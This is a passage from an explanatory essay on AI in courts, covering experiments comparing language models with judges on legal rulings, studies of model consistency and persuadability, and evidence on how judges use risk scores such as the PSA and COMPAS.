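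Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Legally, the defendant's attitude was not supposed to matter. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran it 100 times on GPT-4o, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

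| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Acquittal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Acquittal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The largest gap is in the top row, where the law and sympathy favored opposite sides. GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o and the students were formalists and that the judges were, to some degree, legal realists.

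In the bottom two rows, the students followed precedent better than GPT-4o, which upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent supported acquittal. Real appeal courts uphold most convictions, and Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o had learned this pattern. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so no ruling was strictly unlawful, but a thorough formalist should have reversed more often.

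The judges upheld Horvat's conviction about twice as often when the precedent supported his acquittal, which neither respect for the law nor sympathy can explain. Sympathy made a large difference under one precedent and almost none under the other. The 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so each percentage depends on about eight people, and much of the pattern could be chance. A judge might also have taken Horvat's remorse as a sign that he never meant to aid the crimes, which would be legally relevant, although none gave this as a reason.

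Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's good works but dismissed them. They also gave it a 1949 story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five judges disagree about whether trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would have reversed Horvat's conviction. But when the researchers told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide for itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a "legal realist", it argued that the existing rule was good policy. At least with this model, a court could not have obtained a more lenient ruling by instructing the model to be lenient.

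GPT-4o could not process the whole file, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran therefore reran the case on newer models, several of which could process the full file. In 12 of 14 reruns, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few models ruled differently when the defendant was sympathetic, and one of these was harsher on that defendant. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the group, showed no response to sympathy.

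### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are rare, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is terribly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law would cap it at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

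Which state's law applies depends on where the case is heard. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived at the time. In every version, the accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the friends lived in the other state. Lawyers call the Wyoming test a rule, because it leaves the judge little to decide, and the South Dakota test a standard, because the judge must weigh several factors.

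Klerman and Spamann also varied which friend was more likeable, for instance by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This time sympathy had no clear effect on the judges, but the law did not seem to have much effect either. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight versions.

| Court | What the law required | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
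| Wyoming | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Total | | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older or smaller models scored lower, from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 90% for GPT-4o down to 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the two that scored 100%, so following the law in a case like this is no longer hard for AI.

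The judges seem to have disliked the cap. The law required it in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%, a difference small enough to be chance. Many people think it unfair to deny an injured person most of what a court has found her injuries to be worth, whether or not she is likeable, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. But dislike of the cap cannot explain why nine South Dakota judges applied it when the law did not require it, leaving the woman with a third of her award.

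### What counts as a mistake

Klerman and Spamann decided what the law required, and Posner and Saran are not sure they were right about South Dakota law. Under that state's standard, judges are to consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived. One judge chose Kansas law because the crash, the car rental and the hospital treatment were all in Kansas. That choice counts as an error in the experiment, but it is a reasonable way to apply a vague test.

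The judges' written reasons help to separate discretion from error. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. That was true by the time of the lawsuit, because the driver had moved, but the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened, so these judges misread the law. In Wyoming, two judges avoided the cap by relying on an exception for public policy, and one simply reached the wrong answer. On this more generous count, about a quarter of the 61 judges made a clear legal mistake, instead of nearly half.

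That is still poor compared with GPT-5's result. However, the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, which is less time and help than judges have in real cases, and GPT-5 had no comparable handicap.

In the experiment, 77% of judges followed the law under Wyoming's rule and 46% under South Dakota's standard. This may be because judges obey rules more than standards, but the two tests also differ in substance. A judge who feels that Kansas law should govern an accident in Kansas would follow the law in Wyoming and depart from it in South Dakota, even if both states had firm rules.

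The 200 runs of GPT-5 are also more like one judge hearing the same case 200 times than like 200 judges. This matters because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always took the law of the friends' home state to apply. A court that used it in Wyoming would have decided every such case wrongly, whereas ten of the 13 human judges got it right. GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can answer one legal question correctly, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of others that a court has to answer.

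### Whether departing from the law can be good judging

A formalist would say GPT-5 did the job properly and many of the judges did not. The injured woman's compensation should not depend on which judge she gets. The Kansas legislature chose to cap awards, and voters who dislike the cap can elect legislators who will repeal it. If judges quietly avoid the cap, voters may not know there is anything to object to.

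Posner doubts that following the law more strictly makes someone a better judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran consider the students' formalism the best evidence that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals. If strict rule-following made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, it would make the students better judges too, a conclusion Posner and Saran find absurd.

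The comparison with students proves less than they think. Students would make bad judges for many reasons, such as having no experience of running a trial or assessing witnesses, but the war crimes experiment tested neither skill. It asked people to read a file and apply a precedent, which students practise constantly. Students may be better at that than a bankruptcy judge who has not thought about criminal appeals for 20 years. The accident experiment had no student group, and many of the judges' departures from the law in it were plain misreadings.

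The realist case has to rest on departures that judges make for a good reason, and one possible reason is mercy. Most of the judges spared Horvat when the precedent was against him, and some people will admire them for it. But his work for reconciliation came after the war, so it has little to do with whether he aided war crimes. That work would be a much better reason for a shorter sentence, and sentencing law often lets judges consider remorse. Mercy at the verdict is also bad for defendants like Vuković, because a court that acquits people it likes will tend to convict people it dislikes on the same evidence.

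Discretion is a stronger reason to doubt that stricter judging is better. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they sometimes write a standard and trust judges to notice when the usual answer would be wrong. GPT-5 treated South Dakota's standard as if it were a rule and chose the friends' home state all 100 times. That was the expected answer in every version, so a model that had only memorised "choose the home state" would have scored just as well there, and the experiment could not show whether GPT-5 would recognise an exception.

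Judges can also use discretion against a law's purpose, as New York judges did when they let the seriousness of the charge sway their bail decisions. Posner and Saran say a realist could defend this as a normal way of keeping the law in touch with public opinion. But Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation suggests this practice sent low-risk people to jail without improving court attendance. A departure from the law needs its own justification, beyond the fact that judges have always done it.

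The law also has to develop. The war crimes tribunal could not have changed its position between 2004 and 2014 if its judges had always followed its earlier rulings. Similarly, the judges who avoided the Kansas cap in Klerman and Spamann's 2017 and 2018 experiment were, in a sense, ahead of the law, because the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down in 2019. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, worries that AI in the courts could stop this kind of development.

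Some evidence suggests that models would produce fewer new ideas than people do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 language models grade essays from the Thai bar exam, alongside human examiners. On points the grading rules didn't cover, the examiners split into a majority and a minority view, and none of the models reproduced the minority view. Three of the leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, scoring 0.77 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Grading exams is different from judging cases, but a minority legal view can later become law only if somebody still holds it.

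This is a good argument for keeping people on the highest courts, but it is weaker for trial judges. The Kansas Supreme Court changed the law openly, with reasons that lawyers could read and later courts had to follow, whereas none of the 17 South Dakota judges who wrongly avoided the cap mentioned it in their reasons. Some may have had it in mind, but a judge who departs from the law without saying so does little to develop it.

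Posner thinks language models follow rules because they learned from what he calls the official story, the account in opinions and textbooks that judges only apply the law. An AI that imitated real judges would therefore have to bend the law now and then while claiming in its opinions that it had not. Posner and Saran find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a machine. If they are right, the public would tolerate only a formalist AI judge, and the realist's complaint becomes an argument against having AI judges at all. In the lecture, Posner added that judges belong to a complex institution, subject to higher courts and political pressure, that would be hard to recreate with machines.

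### Codified and equitable justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman expect AI to change what people want from courts. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion in each case, from codified justice, which prefers standard answers to discretion. Because AI is efficient and at least appears impartial, they argue, it will encourage a shift towards codified justice, which will in turn make AI judges more attractive. They expect the greatest effect in criminal cases and appeals, where people have valued discretion most.

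Suppose a state lets a program decide minor thefts. The program works best with clear inputs, so lawmakers replace "the court shall consider the offender's circumstances" with a ten-item checklist. After some years, lawyers stop looking for circumstances that aren't on the list, and a judge who still does seems erratic. The program now follows the law almost perfectly, partly because the state has rewritten the law to suit it. Its high score for following the law would therefore be weak evidence that offenders were getting better justice than before.

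The shift from standards to rules doesn't require machines. American legislatures passed mandatory sentences and sentencing guidelines long before language models existed, partly because judges had been inconsistent. Language models might even slow the shift, since they can read a description of someone's circumstances and don't need the facts sorted into fixed categories. A legislature could keep its vague standard and let the model apply it. But the experiment with GPT-5 suggests a danger that the model would turn the standard into a rule the legislature never voted for.

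### No agreed measure of a right sentence

Posner and Saran could at least compare rulings with what the experimenters thought the law required. If Ryberg is right, no similar comparison is possible for sentencing, because nobody yet has an adequate measure of how well a judge or a machine sentences offenders.

How closely a machine matches judges' sentences would be a poor test of the machine even if judges always agreed with each other. If prejudice leads a judge to give eight months to someone who deserves six, a machine that gives six will be marked wrong. The test counts every disagreement as the machine's error, so it could never show that a machine sentences better than a judge.

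Theories of punishment are too vague to settle the matter. Retributivists want harsher sentences for worse crimes, but sentences of one, two and three years for theft, burglary and robbery would meet that requirement, and so would sentences of two, four and six years.

Ryberg concludes that if nobody can tell which of two different sentences is better, a court cannot judge whether introducing a machine has improved sentencing, or whether judges sentence better with a machine's advice than without it. Keeping a human in charge therefore does not avoid the problem.

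But the same argument applies to human judges. A court that keeps them because they sentence better is relying on a measure that Ryberg says does not exist, so it would need some other reason, such as the value of a human decision or caution about untested change. Comparisons are still possible where the theories agree. Ryberg accepts that everybody can reject a program that gives thieves life sentences, and no serious theory would justify the two extra months that came from the judge's prejudice. Ordinary disagreements are harder to settle, such as when a machine sets six months, an unprejudiced judge sets eight, and there are respectable reasons for both sentences.

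### When the law gives no clear answer

Both sides of the dispute over formalism assume that a machine will at least be consistent. GPT-5 was consistent in the accident case, but GPT-4o was less so in the war crimes appeal. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the rulings changed.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models answer the same legal question consistently, using 500 real cases in which American appeal judges had disagreed. They put each case to each model 20 times in identical words, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43% and Gemini 1.5 in 50.4%. A lawyer who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; they differed only in how much weight they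 gave each argument.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones seem steadier. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 similar cases from the United States, England and Ireland. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given the facts without any arguments, they chose their usual winner in 89% to 97% of runs. These figures are not directly comparable with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, which use a different measure.

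The models were less reliable when Suttle and Lillis gave them arguments from both sides and then swapped the order. The swap changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for those three models and in up to 58% for the weakest. No legal system would accept the order of the arguments as a reason to rule against someone. A person reading the same arguments might also favour whichever side came first, but nobody has run this test on judges.

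One American appeal judge asked a chatbot whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in how such a question is worded can also alter a model's reading of a legal text. In a more modest test, Posner and Saran changed GPT-5's instructions in the accident case and still got the expected ruling every time, probably in part because the law was clear.

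Suttle and Lillis mainly wanted to know how easily a good advocate could persuade a model judge. They had four language models of differing skill write arguments for each side, then shuffled the assignments so that every advocate argued for both winners and losers. The better advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging, whereas each would have won half the time if only the merits counted. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won about two thirds to four fifths of the cases before the leading commercial models and over 90% before one version of DeepSeek.

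A court should want its judges to be somewhat open to persuasion. A judge whom no argument can move has not given the parties a hearing, and a better advocate may win by making a point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis found signs of this, because an advocate did slightly better when it knew the arguments from the real case. But a tenant who writes her own defence could lose to a landlord with a good lawyer even when their cases are equally strong. Suttle (2026) admits in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to sway than AI ones. Cheap AI advocates might narrow the gap between the tenant and the landlord.

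Resistance to argument is not always a good sign either. The advocates had the least influence on a small version of GPT-5, but it changed its ruling in 58% of trials when the order changed, which is close to guessing. The leading models seem to resist for a better reason, since they usually kept their answer even when given only the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a partial exception. It changed its answer in 11% of trials when given a one-sided argument on its own, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier answer, so a judge who argued with it could apparently persuade it to agree.

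Virginia's supreme court removed a judge, James Shull, for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. Posner said in his lecture that when a case is that close, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". A court could instead run each case through the AI many times, with the arguments in both orders, and send it to a judge whenever the answers differed. This would not catch mistakes the AI makes consistently. GPT-4.1, for example, was perfectly consistent in Wyoming but always wrong there. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested 20 times on all 500 cases, but it agreed with the real court only 53% of the time.

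## Whether a judge who receives machine advice still decides

A judge who checks a language model's rulings might catch its consistent mistakes, as long as she does more than sign them. The case for decision support assumes that judges use advice this way, but they may instead ignore good advice, which makes the machine useless, or accept bad advice because of automation bias, in which case the machine is really deciding. Researchers have looked for both failures in American courts, mostly in how judges use risk scores.

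### The field trial in Dane County

The PSA trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first to test by random assignment whether a risk score changes real bail decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes how a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived. The judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on in even-numbered cases, and decided without the PSA in odd-numbered ones. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family.

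Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, which all came before the same judge. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
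| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges followed the PSA 70% of the time, but this judge's decisions matched it that often even when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is deferring to a machine.

The advice changed some decisions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's false positives, false negatives or total errors. They also found that showing the PSA was worthwhile only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. Showing it only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point.

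In the final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But new crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness stayed about the same.

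Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and bail rarely changed how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would stay out of trouble with cash bail but not without it. The second reason can explain why crime did not fall, but not why the judge made as many errors as before. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as right or wrong according to how the defendant would behave on a signature bond, so good advice could have reduced errors even if bail deterred nobody.

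The PSA alone made more mistakes than this judge, so rejecting much of its advice was sensible. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how judges would treat a better tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues think recalibration could make the PSA's recommendations less harsh, and one of them, Kosuke Imai, points out that an algorithm is easier to fix than a person. Another judge might also have responded differently.

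The Associated Press (2019) reported on a bail hearing in Dane County during the trial. The defendant had allegedly thrown a woman to the floor and punched her, and he had missed a court date. After both lawyers had argued, the court official called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, choosing to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". This is a reasonable way to use advice, because the official seems to have considered the case and found the arguments evenly balanced, but the score apparently determined the outcome.

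### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia have had much longer to get used to their risk score, which recommends some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores were just above or below the cutoff for a recommendation. These offenders were nearly alike, so a large difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation.

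Offenders who just qualified for the tool's recommendation of an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool clearly influenced judges, but they often didn't follow it, and fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative got one. Judges also seemed to use it less over the years, which makes automation bias less worrying than it would be if their reliance had grown.

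The scores shifted punishment from low-risk to high-risk offenders but did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out dangerous people.

They think age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young offenders less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

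Many of these overrides would look like mistakes to a researcher who counted only reoffending, which is the omitted payoff problem again.

Other departures are harder to defend, because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps across the state, but the gaps grew in the courts where it had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores on average.

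Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, but their sentences became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may protect a judge from blame for leniency.

Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar pattern in bail. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. Recommendations can also make judges stricter. In a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), a recommendation becomes a default that is hard to reject, so a judge may hesitate to release somebody labelled high-risk.

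Machine advice can weaken a judge's sense of responsibility even though the judge still signs every order. If judges can point to a score when a decision goes wrong, they have less reason to worry about getting it right. That may sometimes improve decisions, because a judge who fears bad press is likely to jail too many people. But it counts against the argument that a person stays responsible when the machine only advises.

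### Judges who improve on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States who often overrode an algorithm. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Unlike in Virginia, leniency towards the young for its own sake was therefore not a legitimate reason to override the algorithm.

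Suppose a judge hears 100 cases and releases 80 people, 14 of whom miss court or are arrested again. If the judge had followed the algorithm and released the 80 people with the lowest risk scores, the number would have been 12. The judge's overrides therefore resulted in two more people missing court or being arrested again, even though the judge released no more people than the algorithm would have.

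Angelova and colleagues, like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate and used other judges' releases to estimate unobserved outcomes.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges in this city did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who did better than the algorithm show that a person and a machine together can outperform the machine alone.

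The better judges stood out because they used information the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups had similar politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so whatever else they had noticed must have helped, but the weaker judges did worse than the imitation, as the New York judges had, so what they added was mostly noise.

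Some of the noise came from the weaker judges giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for serious violence while on release, without detectably improving the results. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

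Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study included only 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people. The study's overall result is more reliable than its description of a good judge. That result doesn't contradict the Dane County trial, because the two courts used different tools.

A court could try to teach the weaker judges what the better ones look for, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. It could instead let only the better judges override the algorithm. But the court would first need many randomly assigned cases to identify the better judges, and judges would surely object to losing part of their independence because of a statistical estimate.

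### Laboratory studies and reviews

Experiments with members of the public also suggest that people take only some of a machine's advice. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions about defendants in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, participants who received advice were more accurate than those who didn't, but considerably less accurate than the algorithm alone.

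Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 studies of what happened when courts or prison services adopted risk-assessment instruments. Incarceration fell, with an odds ratio of 0.63, enough to reduce a rate of 50% to about 39%. Reoffending also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.85. But more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate how much risk scores influence judges. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that more defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, went free before trial after the county adopted the PSA and changed its policies. However, most of the change in release conditions happened at a step before anybody had completed the PSA report, so the scores could have had only a small effect on the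 judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This offers some reassurance to courts that use a points table, but much less to courts that want to use language models.

### Why a written draft may be different

The studies all tested scores or short recommendations. A draft judgment also supplies reasons, so a judge who is leaning towards the same result no longer has to find any. Disagreeing with a draft also takes more work, because a judge who rejects 20 pages may have to spend the afternoon writing another judgment, whereas a bail judge can reject a score of 5 in one sentence.

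But a draft also gives the judge more to check. A judge who remembers the roofer and reads in the rent case draft that nobody can confirm the tenant's story will know that this is wrong. A score of 5 gives the judge no such statement to check. Written reasons could therefore help careful judges find mistakes but make hurried judges more likely to miss them.

An experiment could measure how much a draft influences the result. Researchers would give the rent case to three groups of judges. One group would get a draft for the landlord, another an equally well-written draft for the tenant, and the third no draft. Suppose 80% of the judges given the landlord's draft rule for him, as do 40% of those given the tenant's. If no judge rules against a side because of reading a draft in its favour, then the draft determines who wins for 40% of judges. Comparison with the third group would show how each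 draft had shifted the rulings.

The researchers could also leave the roofer out of some drafts and count how many judges noticed. This would test supervision better than asking judges whether they had read the draft carefully.

### A dilemma about human control

The evidence on scores suggests a dilemma. If judges often override the machine and are usually wrong when they do, keeping them in control makes decisions worse. If they rarely override it, their control may be only formal.

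The machine in this example makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions about whether to jail someone. There are only two possible decisions, so an override is right whenever the machine was wrong. The table shows the total mistakes after the judge's overrides.

| Overrides | If 40% of overrides are right | If 60% of overrides are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 148 |
| 100 | 170 | 130 |

A judge who overrides the advice ten times barely affects the total, however good or bad her judgement, but one who overrides it 100 times affects the total a lot. Whether she should have that power depends on which column she belongs in. Based on Angelova and colleagues' results, most judges belong in the left column.

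By their estimate, for every 1,000 people released, the judges' overrides led to about 24 more who missed court or were arrested again. Someone who shares Walsh's view could accept that result for the sake of a human decision. But victims of the additional crimes would bear part of the harm, and so would low-risk defendants who sat in jail while riskier people went free.

A low override rate does not prove that a judge's control is nominal. If a machine were wrong in ten of 1,000 cases, a perfect judge would override it ten times and a judge who signed everything would never override it, so the two would be hard to tell apart by their override rates. They differ in whether they would notice a mistake, which a court could test by slipping files with known errors into a judge's training.

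More accurate machines would be harder to supervise usefully. If a machine made only ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, a judge who overrode it in 100 of them would be wrong at least 90 times. To find the ten mistakes, she would have to read all 1,000 files carefully, and on most days she would find no mistakes.

Overrides can also serve aims that the machine was not designed to serve, as when judges in Virginia were lenient towards young offenders. This is a good reason to keep some overrides even if they lead to more reoffending. But if a state wants courts to be lenient with young offenders, its legislature could write that into the recommendations, and young offenders would no longer depend on getting a judge who agrees.

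### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Some legal scholars would avoid the problem by giving judge and machine separate tasks. The machine would do work that does not need a judge, such as transcribing hearings, organising files and removing names from published judgments. The judge would weigh the evidence and decide without having to check a machine's opinion. Where the tasks cannot be separated, society would have to choose openly whether the judge or the machine should do them, even if that meant keeping AI out.

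The proposal relies on evidence that people are bad at supervising automation. When a system is nearly always right, the person watching it tends to pay less attention and miss the rare failure. Human oversight can do harm by giving false reassurance. A court might adopt a drafting tool that it would never trust unsupervised, because everybody assumes the judge will catch the errors.

In the rent case, the machine could transcribe the hearing and put the tenant's messages in date order. The judge would read them, decide whom to believe and write the reasons herself, without a machine-written draft that might influence her decision.

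The line is hard to draw. A summary of the hearing that left out the roofer could affect the result as much as a draft would, even though summarising sounds like clerical work. The English courts have piloted summaries, so a strict division would forbid some of what they already do. It would also lose the benefits of combining two opinions, which is what the judges in the burglary example did.

Giving up those benefits makes sense only if supervision works badly. There is little evidence that judges defer blindly to risk scores, so banning them would be premature. The argument for a ban is stronger for draft judgments, because a draft replaces much more of the judge's own thinking. A milder proposal would let a public body adopt such a tool only after publishing evidence that its staff can supervise it. That would put the burden of proof on the court rather than on a litigant who suspects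 that nobody read the file.

### Losing the ability to check

Supervision that works today may not work in 20 years. Sir Geoffrey Vos has worried that people may become unable to check what machines do. Today's judges spent years researching the law, writing arguments and deciding cases without AI. A judge appointed in the 2040s may have corrected thousands of drafts but written very few judgments. If Walsh is right that writing is thinking, that judge would have had less practice at thinking as well as writing.

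A court that banned AI drafts would still end up with less experienced judges, because it recruits them from the legal profession, where junior lawyers learn by doing the research and drafting that AI can now do. Dividing the tasks so that judges still write their own reasons would help, but new judges would still arrive with less experience than their predecessors.

One remedy would be to have judges decide a random tenth of their cases without machine advice. A judge with 600 cases a year would write 60 judgments alone. The court could also compare these cases with the rest, as in Dane County, to see how the advice was changing its rulings. Those 60 cases would take longer to decide, and the litigants might complain that they had missed out by chance on any benefit of the advice.

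Judges' loss of skill would matter less in bail decisions, where a court can check a machine's forecasts against missed court dates even if no judge could have made those forecasts. Legal rulings cannot be checked this way, so an appeal from a machine's ruling is only worth having if the judge hearing it can tell a sound legal argument from one that merely reads well.

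## Whether machine decisions can be fair, explained and challenged

People who lose a case decided by a machine may have little to base an appeal on, even if the appeal judge is capable. They might suspect that the machine is harsher on people like them, but they would need figures to prove it. They would also need reasons for the decision that they can dispute, and a person or institution that has to correct mistakes. People who lose before human judges often lack some of these things too.

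### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again over the next two years. Among those who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

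The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had misinterpreted the data. Estcourt and Marr explain that Northpointe looked at positive predictive value, the share of people with a high rating who go on to reoffend. This was similar in ProPublica's own data, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge could therefore interpret a high rating in much the same way whatever the defendant's race.

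Both sides had their numbers right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two sets of figures are connected:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool rates as high risk.
- p is the share of the whole group who would reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who would reoffend but whom the tool rates as low risk.

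Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend would do so (its positive predictive value), and it fails to flag 30% of those who would reoffend (its false negative rate). Half of Group A would reoffend, compared with 30% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
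| Would not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

In each group, the tool gives a high rating to 70% of the people who would reoffend. Because 60% of its high ratings are correct, there are two wrong ones for every three right ones, which makes 233 wrong high ratings in Group A and 140 in Group B. Group A has more wrong high ratings and fewer people who would not reoffend, so a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high rating in Group A as in Group B.

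In Broward County, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again. With those figures, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly the rates ProPublica reported.

A more accurate tool would shrink the gap without removing it. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would fall to 10% for Group A and 4% for Group B, but Group A's would still be two and a third times as high. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, the only useful tool that could equalise all three measures would be one that never wrongly rated anyone as high risk.

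### Which kind of fairness

A court could narrow the gap by setting a higher threshold for Group A. But it would then jail some members of Group B while releasing members of Group A with the same estimated risk, which many people would call discrimination.

ProPublica's measure captures what matters to a man who would have stayed out of trouble, which is his chance of being treated as dangerous anyway. But the measure can improve simply because the police arrest more harmless people. If they arrested another 500 harmless members of Group A and the tool rated them all as low risk, the group's false positive rate would halve to 23%, even though the same 233 people would still have the wrong rating and 500 more would have been arrested for nothing.

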